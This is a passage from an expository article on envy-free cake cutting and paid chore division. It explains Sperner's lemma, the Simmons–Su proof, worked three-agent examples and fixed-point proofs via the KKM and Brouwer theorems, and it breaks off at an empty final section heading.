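# Fair cake cutting and chore division with compensation

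## What is being shared out, and when is the result fair?

Fair division is the branch of mathematics and economics that studies how to share things among people who want different parts of them. Its best-known problem is cake cutting, in which several agents (people, firms or any other party that takes a share) split a cake whose parts differ. One agent may like the icing and another the fruit, so even when the slices weigh the same, someone may prefer another agent's slice. Chore division with compensation is a related problem. A household or a university department has a list of jobs that nobody will do for nothing, and a sum of money to divide among the jobs. Cake cutting requires choosing where to cut, and chore division requires setting the pay for each job. The question is whether these choices can always be made so that each agent gets a piece, or a job with its pay, that they like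 at least as much as any other.

An envy-free division that gives each agent one connected piece exists for any number of agents, under fairly mild assumptions. *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) credits the result for cakes to Walter Stromquist and Douglas Woodall, who both published proofs in 1980.

### The cake as a line

The usual model represents the cake simply as the interval from 0 to 1, and the simplest kind of piece is a smaller interval within it. Gale (1993) thought a loaf of bread might be a better picture, since every cut goes straight across. If each agent gets a single interval, called a contiguous piece, then n agents need n − 1 cuts.

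Contiguity matters when scattered pieces are of little use. Mackenzie and Suzuki give the example of a shared facility, where a user may need one unbroken period, and *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents* (Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) adds the division of land. Requiring contiguity also makes the problem much harder. Gale reports that Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier showed in 1961 that, if agents may receive any collection of pieces, however small, there is a division into n shares that every agent considers exactly equal. This is generally impossible when each agent must receive a single interval.

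The lengths of the pieces, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ from left to right, determine the cuts. None of them is negative, and they add up to 1. The set of all such lists is called a simplex. It is a line segment for two agents, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. Its dimension is one less than the number of agents, because the other lengths determine the last one.

For three agents, the possible ways to cut the cake form a triangle with one corner for each piece. At the corner (1, 0, 0), piece 1 is the whole cake and the other two are empty. Along the opposite side, piece 1 is empty, and pieces 2 and 3 share the cake in varying proportions. At points inside the triangle, all three pieces have some length. Points close together represent nearly identical cuts, which is why questions about cakes are easy to turn into questions about geometry. The coordinates measure physical length rather than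 value, so a piece of length 0.1 may well be an agent's favourite.

### Chores, pay and rent

The cake can be replaced with n chores and a fixed budget. Each agent does exactly one whole chore, and the entire budget is spent on pay. A pay vector lists the pay for each chore. Dividing each entry by the budget gives n non-negative numbers that add up to 1, which is a point of the same simplex. Azrieli and Shmaya (2018), in *Rental Harmony with Roommates*, treat cakes and paid chores as mathematically the same problem, and give administrative tasks in an academic department as an example of paid chores. With three tasks and a budget of 300, some points of the triangle have the following meanings.

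| Point | As a cake | As pay |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), a corner | Both cuts at 1; piece 1 is everything | Task 1 pays 300, the others nothing |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0), on a side | Cuts at 0.5 and 1; piece 3 is empty | Tasks 1 and 2 pay 150 each, task 3 nothing |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), inside | Cuts at 0.2 and 0.7 | The tasks pay 60, 150 and 90 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the centre | Cuts at 1/3 and 2/3 | Each task pays 100 |

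Paying people for chores makes it possible to require that nobody envies anyone else. Without pay, two flatmates who both dislike cleaning more than doing the accounts cannot split those two jobs without one of them envying the other. Research on dividing whole chores without pay therefore uses weaker standards. *Comparison-Based Fair Division of Indivisible Chores* (2026) describes one that requires only that an agent's envy disappear once a single chore is removed from that agent's own list. If everybody has just one chore, every allocation meets this standard, because an agent with no chores envies nobody.

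In rent division, each housemate takes one room, and the point of the simplex gives each room's fraction of the total rent. Because the housemates pay these shares, a zero entry makes a room attractive, whereas it makes a piece of cake or a chore unappealing.

The phrase "chore division" has two meanings. In the table above, it means assigning whole chores with pay attached. In the older problem, which Martin Gardner posed in his 1978 puzzle book *aha! Insight*, people cut up one unpleasant, divisible thing so that each person thinks their own share is the smallest, and no money changes hands. *Four-Person Envy-Free Chore Division* (Peterson and Su, 2002) gives the examples of a lawn to mow and a list of jobs that people split by time. Its procedure for four people uses up to 16 cuts, so one person's share may be in several pieces. *Connected EF1 Allocations Exist in Discrete Chore Cutting*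 (2026) dates the first bounded step-by-step method for any number of people to 2018.

In Gardner's problem, a larger coordinate means more work, just as it means more rent in the rent problem. *Rental Harmony* (Su, 1999) derives a result for Gardner's problem from a theorem about rent by treating the payments as chores and ignoring the rooms. In the paid version, however, a larger coordinate means more money, so paid chores behave like cake.

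### Favourites

Each point of the simplex specifies the pieces or the pay on offer, which everybody can see. An agent's favourite set at that point consists of the items the agent likes at least as well as every other item. Azrieli and Shmaya write Lᵢ(p) for the favourite set of agent i at the point p. The set always has at least one member, and it has more when there are ties. If the agent puts a number on each piece, the favourites are the pieces with the highest number, but the definition also works for an agent who can only pick out a favourite.

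An envy-free assignment at p gives each agent i a different item from Lᵢ(p). Whether one exists depends on p. Suppose that at some pay vector for three chores, Ana's favourites are chores 1 and 2, Ben's only favourite is chore 1, and Cleo's favourites are chores 2 and 3. Then Ben takes chore 1, Ana takes 2, Cleo takes 3, and nobody would rather swap. If Ana's only favourite were also chore 1, she and Ben would both need it, so no assignment would be envy-free at that pay vector and the pay would have to change.

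An agent's opinion of a chore may also depend on the pay for other chores. Su lets preferences depend on the entire set of cuts, though not on what the other agents choose, and Azrieli and Shmaya argue that this generality is useful when there are prices. One reason they give is that buyers can learn something about a suburb's quality from house prices in the suburb next to it, so a price change in one can alter what people want in the other. Another is that people care who their neighbours are, and the price of the neighbouring room may indicate who will live there.

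They also describe a car buyer who is not inferring anything from prices. When the top model is very expensive, this buyer takes the middle one and keeps it for years. When the top model gets cheaper, the buyer takes the cheapest car now and saves up for the top one, even though the other two prices have not changed. Pay could affect preferences over chores too, since startlingly high pay for one task could make people wonder what is wrong with it, and perhaps with the task next to it on the list. If we allow preferences this general, we can't tell whether an agent prefers cleaning at 50 to cooking at 40 without also knowing what every other chore pays.

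The requirement that preferences be closed is hard to do without. Preferences are closed if an item that is a favourite at every point of a convergent sequence is also a favourite at the limit. If Ben counts cleaning among his favourites when it pays 41, 40.1, 40.01 and so on, he must also count it when it pays 40. Gale's example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose two agents care only about a cherry at 0.5, which cannot be split. If the cut falls to the left of the cherry, both want the right-hand piece. If it falls to the right, both want the left-hand piece. A cut at exactly 0.5 leaves the cherry on one side, say the left, so both want the left-hand piece. Their preferences are then not closed, because the right-hand piece is their favourite for every cut just short of 0.5 but not at 0.5 itself. Since no cut makes either agent indifferent between the pieces, both always want the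 same one, and no envy-free assignment exists.

### Envy and other standards

An older standard, proportionality, requires only that each agent value their own share at 1/n of the whole or more. Envy-freeness also requires that no agent prefer another's share to their own. If one of three agents values their own share at a third of the cake and another's at half, the division can be proportional but is not envy-free.

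The study of fair division began with proportionality. Three Polish mathematicians, Hugo Steinhaus, Bronisław Knaster and Stefan Banach, began working on fair division during the Second World War, according to MacTutor's *Knaster*. Steinhaus extended the old two-person method, in which one person cuts and the other chooses, to three people. He could not extend it to four and put the problem to colleagues. Banach and Knaster solved it in the mid-1940s, according to Macmillan's *Cake-Division Procedures*.

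Dubins and Spanier later gave a version with a moving knife. The knife moves from left to right, and the first agent who thinks the piece behind it is worth 1/n of the cake calls out, takes that piece and leaves. The others then continue in the same way. Everyone gets a contiguous piece worth at least 1/n to them, but an agent who leaves early has no say in how the others divide the remainder and may well envy one of them.

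Economists usually trace the no-envy criterion to Duncan Foley's 1967 work. Heilmann and Wintein, in *No envy*, found that Jan Tinbergen, later a Nobel laureate, had set it out with graphs and equations in a Dutch journal in 1930. They illustrate the criterion with a case close to that of paid chores, in which someone with an easy job and a low salary might not envy someone with a hard job and a high one.

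A division without envy can still be wasteful. Gale imagines two people sharing a loaf that each sees as symmetric about its middle. If they cut it at the midpoint, neither envies the other. But if one loves crust and the other would rather avoid it, both would be better off with the first taking the two ends and the second taking the middle, although the first would then have two separate pieces.

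Among contiguous divisions, this kind of waste cannot happen, provided a larger interval is never worth less than a smaller one inside it. Gale's proof compares an envy-free division with any different way of cutting the cake into n intervals. Some interval I of the first strictly contains some interval J of the second. The agent who would get J likes I at least as well as J, and likes their present piece at least as well as I. That agent gains nothing by the change, so no other contiguous division makes everybody strictly better off.

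### Two agents

Cut and choose divides a cake fairly between two agents. One agent cuts the cake into two pieces that they like equally, the other takes the piece they prefer, and the cutter keeps the remaining piece. When agents can give pieces numerical values, Mackenzie and Suzuki count only two questions: one to find the cutter's halfway point and one to find what one side is worth to the chooser.

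A cutter with closed preferences can always find such a cut if they are hungry, meaning that an empty piece is never among their favourites. The proof doesn't require numerical values for the pieces. Let A be the set of cut positions from 0 to 1 at which the left piece is among the cutter's favourites, and B the set at which the right piece is. Both sets are closed, and together they cover the whole segment because the cutter always has at least one favourite. Neither set is empty, because a hungry cutter wants the right piece when the cut is at 0 and the left piece when it is at 1. Two non-empty closed sets that cover a segment must intersect, and the cutter is indifferent between the pieces at any position in both sets.

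Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues describe a variant in which both agents mark their halfway point and the cut goes at the mark further to the right. If Ana's mark is at 0.4 and Ben's is at 0.6, the cut goes at 0.6, where Ben is indifferent and Ana prefers the left piece, so she gets it. Any cut from 0.4 to 0.6 works if a longer piece is never worth less, because Ana likes the left piece at least as well as the right, and Ben likes the right at least as well as the left. But with a cut at 0.4, Ana is indifferent and Ben gets the piece he prefers. So in cut and choose it is generally better to be the chooser, at least if the cutter honestly cuts at their own halfway point.

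Two chores with pay work the same way. Suppose a budget of 100 is split between cleaning and accounts. Ana is indifferent between them when cleaning pays 70 and accounts pays 30, and Ben is indifferent when cleaning pays 40 and accounts pays 60. Assume also that shifting pay towards a chore always makes it more attractive.

| Pay for cleaning | Ana's favourites | Ben's favourites | Envy-free assignment |
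|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | Accounts | Accounts | None |
| 40 | Accounts | Both | Ben cleans, Ana does the accounts |
| Between 40 and 70 | Accounts | Cleaning | Ben cleans, Ana does the accounts |
| 70 | Both | Cleaning | Ben cleans, Ana does the accounts |
| Above 70 | Cleaning | Cleaning | None |

Any cleaning pay from 40 to 70 therefore gives Ben the cleaning and Ana the accounts without envy. This leaves the split of 30 units of money undecided. At one end of the range Ben gets 40 and Ana 60, and at the other Ben gets 70 and Ana 30. Choosing the midpoint, 55, would require a further principle. If Ana sets the pay honestly and Ben picks the chore, she sets 70 for cleaning and 30 for the accounts. Ben then cleans for 70, the top of the range, so the chooser again does well.

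With three agents, it is no longer enough for one person to be indifferent between the pieces. Ana can cut the cake into three pieces she likes equally, and if Ben and Cleo want different pieces, nobody envies anyone. If they want the same piece, somebody has to move a cut, and Ana no longer likes the pieces equally. Gale describes John Selfridge's solution, in which Ben trims the contested piece until he likes it as much as his second choice. The three then share out the larger pieces and divide the trimmings separately. This takes at most five cuts and removes all envy, but an agent can end up with pieces from separate parts of the cake.

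## Why can a cake always be cut so that each agent gets a favourite piece?

When each of three or more agents must receive a single interval, disputes can't be settled by sharing out trimmings. An envy-free division still always exists if the agents are hungry and their preferences are closed. The agents don't have to assign numerical values to the pieces or even prefer more cake to less.

Stromquist and Woodall found this theorem independently, according to *Envy-free cake division without assuming the players prefer nonempty pieces* (Meunier and Zerbib, 2018). Both originally proved it for agents who value a piece at the sum of the values of its parts. Woodall's proof appeared in *Dividing a cake fairly* (1980). Stromquist used a fixed-point theorem, a kind of result that Gale calls "notoriously nonconstructive". His proof therefore shows that suitable cuts exist, but not where they are.

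Forest Simmons, a graduate student inspired by Stromquist's article, found a more elementary proof. Simmons presented it to maths clubs and high-school groups but never submitted it for publication. Su heard about it from Simmons's teacher, Michael Starbird, and published it in 1999. The proof uses Sperner's lemma, a fact about labelled triangles that takes about a page to prove.

### Sperner's lemma

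Emanuel Sperner published the lemma in 1928. It concerns a large triangle with corners numbered 1, 2 and 3, divided into small triangles, any two of which share a whole side, a single corner or nothing. Every corner of every small triangle has a label, which is 1, 2 or 3. Each corner of the large triangle must be labelled with its own number, and a point on a side of the large triangle must be labelled with the number of one of the two corners at the ends of that side. Points in the interior can have any label. A labelling that follows these rules is called a Sperner labelling.

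The lemma states that an odd number of the small triangles have all three labels. Since zero is even, there is at least one. Here is a Sperner labelling with nine small triangles, where main corner 1 is at the bottom left, 2 at the bottom right and 3 at the top:

```
            3
          3   2
        1   1   3
      1   2   1   2
```

The proof of the lemma treats the large triangle as a house and each small triangle as a room. A door is any side of a room with label 1 at one end and label 2 at the other. Doors to the outside can only be on the bottom side of the house, because the left side has no 2s and the right side has no 1s. The labels along the bottom start at 1 in one corner and end at 2 in the other, so they change an odd number of times. Each change is a door, so the house has an odd number of outside doors.

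A room with a door has a 1, a 2 and one other label. If the other label is 3, the room has exactly one door. If it is 1 or 2, the room has exactly two. So no room has more than two doors, and the rooms with exactly one are the fully labelled rooms, which have all three labels.

Suppose we enter the house through an outside door and keep walking, leaving each room by its second door if it has one. We can't return to a room we have already visited, because that room would need a third door. There are finitely many rooms, so the walk must end, either in a fully labelled room or back outside through a different door on the bottom side.

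Each walk that starts and ends outside uses two outside doors. Since the number of outside doors is odd, an odd number of them lead to fully labelled rooms. Any fully labelled rooms that no walk from outside reaches come in pairs, because a walk that starts in one must end in another. The total number of fully labelled rooms is therefore odd.

All of these cases occur in the diagram. The bottom row reads 1, 2, 1, 2, so there are three outside doors. A walk through the left-hand door passes through three rooms and comes back out through the middle door. The right-hand door leads directly into a room with labels 1, 2 and 3. The other two fully labelled rooms share a door, which joins the 1 at the centre of the house to the 2 above and to the right of it.

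Su traces this argument to work by Daniel Cohen in 1967 and Harold Kuhn in 1968. A quicker proof adds up the number of doors in each room. This counts every inside door twice and every outside door once, so the total is odd. Rooms with two doors add an even number to the total, so the number of rooms with one door is odd. Unlike the walk, this count doesn't show how to find such a room. *Achieving rental harmony with a secretive roommate* (2017) gives the walk and another proof, which turns the labels into a continuous map from the triangle to itself.

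The lemma holds in every dimension. For a tetrahedron with labels 1 to 4, the boundary rule is that a point on the face opposite main corner j never has label j. A room is now a small tetrahedron, and a door is a triangular side of a room with labels 1, 2 and 3. Outside doors can only be on the face opposite main corner 4, because each of the other faces lacks one of these labels. That face is a triangle with a Sperner labelling, so by the argument above it contains an odd number of small triangles with all three labels. These triangles are the outside doors.

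A room with a door again has either one or two doors. If its fourth label is 4, it has one door and is fully labelled. If its fourth label repeats one of the others, as in 1, 2, 3 and 3, it has two doors, one for each 3. The same walk therefore proves the lemma for a tetrahedron, and repeating the argument proves it for each higher dimension from the dimension below.

### From labels to pieces of cake

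In the Simmons–Su proof, the large simplex is the set of all ways to cut the cake. The proof divides this simplex into small cells with n corners each, and assigns every corner an owner from among the n agents so that the corners of each cell all have different owners.

For three agents, one suitable arrangement uses the points (a, b, c)/N, where a, b and c are non-negative whole numbers that add up to N. Alice owns the points where b − c leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3, Betty those where it leaves 1, and Cem those where it leaves 2. Between any two corners of a small triangle, b − c differs by 1 or 2, so each corner has a different owner.

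The owner of each point then names the piece they would choose if the cake were cut as that point specifies, and the number of that piece becomes the point's label. An owner with several favourites may name any of them. The other agents don't need to say anything about that point.

If the agents are hungry, the result is a Sperner labelling. Nobody names piece j at a point where piece j is empty, which is the rule for the boundary. For example, at the corner (1, 0, 0), piece 1 is the whole cake, so the owner names piece 1. On the side where piece 3 is empty, nobody names piece 3. The labels can come from different agents because every agent would follow the rule. This is the only step of the proof that requires hunger.

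By Sperner's lemma, some small cell has all n labels. Its n corners represent slightly different ways to cut the cake, and each corner's owner has chosen a different piece. When the cells are tiny, the corners represent almost the same division.

To get a single division, we repeat the procedure with smaller and smaller cells. Each repetition gives a fully labelled cell, and because the simplex is closed and bounded, some subsequence of these cells shrinks towards a single point p. There are only n! ways to match n agents with n pieces, so at least one matching occurs infinitely often in that subsequence. We keep only the cells with that matching. Suppose Alice names piece 2 as a favourite at her corner of each one. These corners converge to p and her preferences are closed, so piece 2 is also among her favourites at p. The same reasoning applies to the other agents, so the matching is an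 envy-free assignment at p.

The proof needs closedness only in this last step. In Gale's cherry example, the label is 2 wherever the cut is to the left of the cherry and 1 everywhere else, so each subdivision still has a small cell with both labels. These cells shrink towards 0.5, but at 0.5 both agents want piece 1.

### How hungry do the agents have to be?

Authors define hunger in slightly different ways. Su requires that agents prefer any piece containing cake to an empty piece, which is more than the proof needs. An agent who cares only about the strawberries at one end of the cake might think a slice without strawberries is no better than nothing, but she would still never choose an empty piece, because some other piece always has strawberries. Papaz and Jojić (2025), in *On a Question of Mirzakhani and Vondrák concerning Sperner Labelings*, require only that every favourite piece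 have positive length, which is the definition used here.

Even this is stronger than necessary. In *Using the KKM theorem*, McGinnis and Zerbib (2024) assume only that each agent has at least one favourite piece of positive length. An agent may then be indifferent between an empty piece and a non-empty one, provided they name the non-empty piece when asked. The paper also shows that the cake theorem is a covering theorem stated in different terms.

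Agents are always hungry if their values are non-negative, add up across pieces, and total 1 for the whole cake. However the cake is cut, such an agent values the best of the n pieces at 1/n or more and an empty piece at 0. An agent who would rather have no cake would choose piece 2 or piece 3 at (1, 0, 0), since both are empty, and the labels might no longer follow Sperner's rule.

For each hungry agent with closed preferences, there is a positive length below which a piece is never a favourite. Otherwise, the agent would have favourites with lengths tending to zero, and some sequence of the corresponding points would converge to a point where an empty piece was a favourite, contradicting hunger. An agent who always wanted the smallest non-empty piece would therefore not meet the theorem's conditions.

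### Alice, Betty and Cem

Suppose Alice values the cake evenly, Betty values it more towards the right and Cem more towards the left. Betty's value density is 2x, so a piece from u to v is worth v² − u² to her. Cem's density is 2(1 − x), so the same piece is worth (1 − u)² − (1 − v)² to him. Each of them values the whole cake at 1.

With N = 3, the triangle has ten points and nine small triangles. The table shows what happens when each owner names a favourite piece.

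| (a, b, c) | Cuts | Owner | Owner's values for pieces 1, 2, 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 1 and 1 | Alice | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 2/3 and 1 | Betty | 4/9, 5/9, 0 | 2 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 1/3 and 1 | Cem | 5/9, 4/9, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 3, 0) | 0 and 1 | Alice | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 2/3 and 2/3 | Cem | 8/9, 0, 1/9 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1/3 and 2/3 | Alice | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 (tie) |
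| (0, 2, 1) | 0 and 2/3 | Betty | 0, 4/9, 5/9 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 1/3 and 1/3 | Betty | 1/9, 0, 8/9 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 0 and 1/3 | Cem | 0, 5/9, 4/9 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 3) | 0 and 0 | Alice | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |

These are the labels in the diagram above. Alice is indifferent between all three pieces at the centre, and if she names piece 1 there, exactly three of the nine small triangles are fully labelled:

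- (1, 2, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 2, 1), where Cem names the left piece, Alice the middle and Betty the right.
- (1, 1, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2), where Alice names the left piece, Cem the middle and Betty the right.
- (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), where the agents name the same pieces as in the previous triangle.

The last two triangles are misleading, because no envy-free division gives Cem the middle piece. He prefers the left side of the cake, so he would accept the middle piece only if it were longer than the left one. Then whoever got the left piece, Alice or Betty, would prefer the middle. Cem can't have the right piece either, since he would accept it only if it were the longest, and then Alice would envy him. So Cem must get the left piece. By symmetry, Betty must get the right one, which leaves the middle for Alice. Once the cells are small enough, every fully labelled triangle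 has this matching, because otherwise the limit argument would produce an envy-free division with a different matching.

Cuts at 0.3 and 0.7 are envy-free, as the agents' values for the three pieces show.

| Agent | Left, 0 to 0.3 | Middle, 0.3 to 0.7 | Right, 0.7 to 1 | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cem | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.09 | Left |
| Alice | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Middle |
| Betty | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.51 | Right |

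Cuts at t and 1 − t give an envy-free division for any t from 2 − √3 (about 0.268) to 1/3. That includes the centre of the triangle, t = 1/3, where Cem values the left piece at 5/9, Betty values the right piece at 5/9 and Alice is happy with the middle. The grid therefore contained an exact solution, but it couldn't be identified from the labels, because only Alice had to answer at the centre and she happened to name the left piece. If she had named the middle piece, there would again be three fully labelled triangles, all with the correct matching, and the division at 0.3 and 0.7 would be inside one of them.

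### Finding owners for more agents

Some ways of dividing up the simplex don't allow a suitable choice of owners. Suppose five small triangles meet at a point inside the large triangle, and Alice owns that point. Its five neighbours form a ring, and their owners would have to alternate between Betty and Cem, which is impossible with an odd number. Su remarks that the triangular grid for three agents "does not generalize easily", and uses barycentric subdivision for larger groups.

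Barycentric subdivision splits a triangle into six smaller triangles by joining its centre to its corners and to the midpoints of its sides. The corners of each smaller triangle are one original corner, one midpoint and the centre. If Alice owns the original corners, Betty the midpoints and Cem the centre, then each smaller triangle's corners have three different owners. A tetrahedron has four types of point (corners, midpoints of edges, centres of faces and the centre of the whole), and it splits into 24 smaller tetrahedra, each with one point of each type. In general, an n-cornered cell has n types of point, one for each agent.

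Repeating the subdivision makes the cells as small as desired. Ownership depends only on the final round. One agent owns all the points that existed before that round, and each of the others owns one type of new point. *Existence and Optimality of Envy-Free random allocations* (2026) uses the same subdivision on a simplex of weights instead of cuts.

*How to cut a discrete cake fairly* (2022) points out that Kuhn's triangulation, which places the cuts at multiples of 1/N, also allows a suitable choice of owners. The corners of each cell are a starting position and the n − 1 positions that follow as the cuts move one step to the right, one after another, in an order that never makes one cut overtake another. A corner's owner is given by the sum of its cuts' positions, measured in steps, as a remainder on division by n. Each move raises the sum by 1, so the n corners have different remainders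 and therefore different owners. With three agents, this produces the triangular grid of the example.

Kuhn's triangulation also needs far fewer cells than barycentric subdivision. For four agents, each round of barycentric subdivision is only guaranteed to shrink the cells to three-quarters of their previous size. It takes 17 rounds, which produce about 3 × 10²³ cells, to guarantee that no cut differs by more than 0.01 between the corners of a cell. Kuhn's triangulation achieves this with N = 100 and a million cells.

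### Stopping before the limit

If we stop before taking the limit, the proof gives a procedure for finding an approximate division. We choose a small cell size, walk to a fully labelled cell, cut the cake as one of its corners specifies, and give each agent the piece they named. A point needs a label only when the walk reaches it, so the agents don't have to label them all.

For three agents, the search starts at main corner 1 and moves along the bottom side, following the walk from each new door it reaches. If a walk leads back out of the triangle, the search continues along the bottom side from there. In the ten-point example, the search needs the labels of seven points. With four agents, a fully labelled triangle on the bottom face of the tetrahedron is a door to the interior, so a walk that reaches one on that face can continue inside. Su shows how to link the walks in successive dimensions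 so that the search always reaches a fully labelled cell.

The error in the result is a physical distance. Segal-Halevi (2017), in *Fairly Dividing a Cake after Some Parts Were Burnt in the Oven*, defines an error of at most δ to mean that, for each agent, moving the cuts by at most δ is enough to make that agent's piece a favourite. A small δ doesn't guarantee that the agent has little envy. If everything Ana likes is in a strip a thousandth of the cake wide, she could lose all of it to an error of a thousandth. In the ten-point example, the error is large in both distance and envy. If we use the corner (1, 2, 0) of the triangle that has the correct matching, the cuts are at 1/3 and 1, and Betty gets an empty piece.

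If the agents' values aren't too concentrated in any part of the cake, moving a cut slightly changes the value of a piece only slightly. In the example, no agent's density exceeds 2, so moving a cut by 1/N changes the value of a neighbouring piece by at most 2/N. The middle piece has two cuts and each end piece has one, so the difference in value between two pieces can change by at most 6/N. With N = 600, nobody values another agent's piece at more than 0.01 above their own. For agents in general, Su shows that if their values change continuously with the cuts, then for any desired accuracy there is a small enough cell size, without specifying how small.

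The approximation also can't simply be rounded to an exact solution on the grid. Papaz and Jojić note that an envy-free division may not exist when all lengths must be multiples of a fixed unit. For instance, if two agents value a cake evenly along its length and can cut it only at 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, both always want the longer piece.

Stromquist (2008) proved in *Envy-free cake divisions cannot be found by finite protocols* that no procedure using finitely many questions can guarantee an exact envy-free division into contiguous pieces for three or more agents. Finitely many questions are enough for an approximate division, and Mackenzie and Suzuki study how many are needed.

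## How do fixed-point theorems turn overlapping preferences into an assignment?

The Simmons–Su proof uses a grid of points, each labeled by one agent. In another proof of the same theorem, which needs no grid, all the cuts at which an agent likes a particular piece form one region of the simplex. The proof then shows that the regions of different agents overlap at a point where everyone can have a different piece that they like.

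### Brouwer's theorem and the KKM theorem

By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map f from a simplex to itself has a fixed point, which is a point x where f(x) = x. If the simplex is the segment from 0 to 1, then f(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1, so by continuity it equals 0 somewhere.

Knaster, who worked on fair division with Steinhaus and Banach, had published a related result, the KKM theorem, with Kazimierz Kuratowski and Stefan Mazurkiewicz in 1929. Suppose that n closed sets A₁, …, Aₙ cover the simplex and that each Aᵢ contains no point at which xᵢ = 0. Then some point belongs to all n sets.

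To apply this to a cake, let Aᵢ be the set of cuts at which Ana likes piece i. These sets are closed because her preferences are closed, and they cover the simplex because she always has a favourite. If she is hungry, Aᵢ contains no cut that leaves piece i empty. The theorem therefore gives a cut at which Ana is indifferent between all n pieces.

The original theorem has a weaker boundary condition, which requires only that every point lie in at least one Aᵢ with xᵢ > 0. This is the weak form of hunger that McGinnis and Zerbib use for cakes.

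Asada, Frick and colleagues (2017), in *Fair division and generalizations of Sperner- and KKM-type results*, derive the KKM theorem from Brouwer's in a few lines. Suppose no point belongs to all n sets A₁, …, Aₙ. Let dᵢ(x) be the distance from x to Aᵢ. At every point at least one of these distances is positive, so we can divide them by their sum to get a new point of the simplex, f(x). The map f is continuous, so it has a fixed point x. Some Aᵢ with xᵢ > 0 contains x. Then dᵢ(x) = 0, so the i-th coordinate of f(x) is also 0, which contradicts f(x) = x.

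Brouwer's theorem also follows from the KKM theorem. Given a continuous map f, let Aᵢ be the set of points x where f does not increase the i-th coordinate. The coordinates of x and f(x) have the same sum, so f cannot increase every positive coordinate of x, and the sets satisfy the weaker boundary condition. At a point in all n sets, no coordinate increases. Since the sum stays the same, none decreases either, so the point is fixed.

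If all the agents have the same preferences, the KKM theorem is enough, because it gives a cut at which they are all indifferent between the pieces, so any assignment is envy-free. If their preferences differ, each agent is indifferent at a different cut, and a cut that makes one agent indifferent may not allow an envy-free assignment. Betty, who values the right side of the cake more, is indifferent when the cuts are at about 0.577 and 0.816, but Alice and Cem then both want only the left piece.

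### A theorem for agents who disagree

Gale's *Equilibrium in a Discrete Exchange Economy with Money* (1984) extended the KKM theorem to n agents with different preferences. Each agent has one set for each piece, containing the cuts at which the agent likes that piece. If every agent's sets satisfy the KKM conditions, some cut allows each agent to receive a different piece that they like. Gale called the three-agent case the "red, white and blue lemma". If three people each paint a triangle in these colours, following the KKM conditions, some point is red in one person's painting, white in another's and blue in the third's.

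Gale's paper is about markets and doesn't mention cake. Each trader has some money, owns at most one object, such as a house, and wants at most one. Gale wanted to show that there are prices at which every trader can get what they demand. Nobody will buy an object at or above some maximum price, and the proof considers only price lists in which at least one object is free. It maps these lists to points of the simplex so that an object at the maximum price has coordinate 0. An object too expensive for anyone to buy then corresponds to an empty piece of cake.

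Asada and colleagues credit Oleg Musin with noticing that Gale's theorem is equivalent to the existence of envy-free cake divisions, and say that Su didn't know of Gale's work when he published the proof by Sperner's lemma.

### Averaging the agents

Gale's proof is about half a page long. Avvakumov and Karasev (2019), in *Envy-free division using mapping degree*, fill in the details as follows.

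For each piece i and agent j, let gᵢⱼ(x) be 1 on the set Aᵢⱼ, where agent j likes piece i. Outside Aᵢⱼ, let gᵢⱼ fall continuously to 0 at a small distance ε from the set and stay 0 beyond that. Aᵢⱼ is closed and doesn't touch the side where piece i is empty, so there is a gap between them. If ε is smaller than this gap, gᵢⱼ is 0 all along that side.

Each agent likes at least one piece at every cut, so g₁ⱼ + … + gₙⱼ is at least 1. Dividing each gᵢⱼ by this sum gives continuous weights fᵢⱼ with

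f₁ⱼ + f₂ⱼ + … + fₙⱼ = 1.

In other words, each agent has one unit of weight and divides it among the pieces that are favourites either at x or at some cut close to x. We then average over the agents:

hᵢ = (fᵢ₁ + fᵢ₂ + … + fᵢₙ)/n.

The numbers h₁, …, hₙ are non-negative and add up to 1, so h = (h₁, …, hₙ) is a continuous map from the simplex to itself. If piece i is empty at x, no agent gives it any weight, so hᵢ(x) = 0. The map therefore sends every face of the simplex into itself and, in particular, keeps each corner fixed.

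We want a cut x at which h(x) is the centre of the simplex, c = (1/n, …, 1/n), because the agents' combined weight on each piece is then exactly 1. Suppose there is no such cut. Then for every x, the ray from h(x) through c meets the boundary at a point r(x). The map r is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem r(x) = x for some x. This x is on the boundary, so one of its coordinates, xᵢ, is 0, and hᵢ(x) is also 0. But c lies on the line segment between h(x) and x, so its i-th coordinate would also have to be 0, and it is 1/n. This contradiction shows that h(x) = c for some cut x.

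### Mapping degree

The mapping degree gives another proof of this step that also works under some other boundary conditions. The degree is an integer that counts, with sign, how many times a map wraps the boundary of a simplex around itself. For three agents, the simplex is a triangle, and h sends each side into itself. So when x goes once around the boundary, h(x) also goes around once, although it may sometimes stop or double back. The degree is therefore 1.

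Now let the loop followed by x shrink to a point inside the triangle. If h never reached the centre, then at every stage we could count how many times h(x) goes around the centre. This count would change continuously and always be a whole number, so it would have to stay the same. But it starts at 1, and it is 0 once the loop is a point and h(x) no longer moves. So h must reach the centre at some stage.

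In higher dimensions, Panina and Živaljević (*Envy-free division in the presence of a dragon*, 2021) find the degree of h by moving each h(x) in a straight line to x. If x is on the boundary, x and h(x) lie in a common face, so the moving point stays on the boundary. The degree doesn't change during this motion, which ends at the identity map, whose degree is 1. Avvakumov and Karasev get the same answer by working up from the corners through faces of increasing dimension.

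Any nonzero degree would also force the map to reach the centre, so a boundary rule that gives a different degree, as the rule for free rooms can, may still guarantee an assignment.

However, some boundary rule is necessary. Avvakumov and Karasev show that any continuous map f that misses the centre gives an example with no envy-free assignment. Let every agent like piece i at every cut x where the i-th coordinate of f(x) is the largest. These identical agents have closed preferences and always have a favourite, but they are never indifferent between all n pieces, so every cut has a piece that nobody wants.

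### From weights to an assignment

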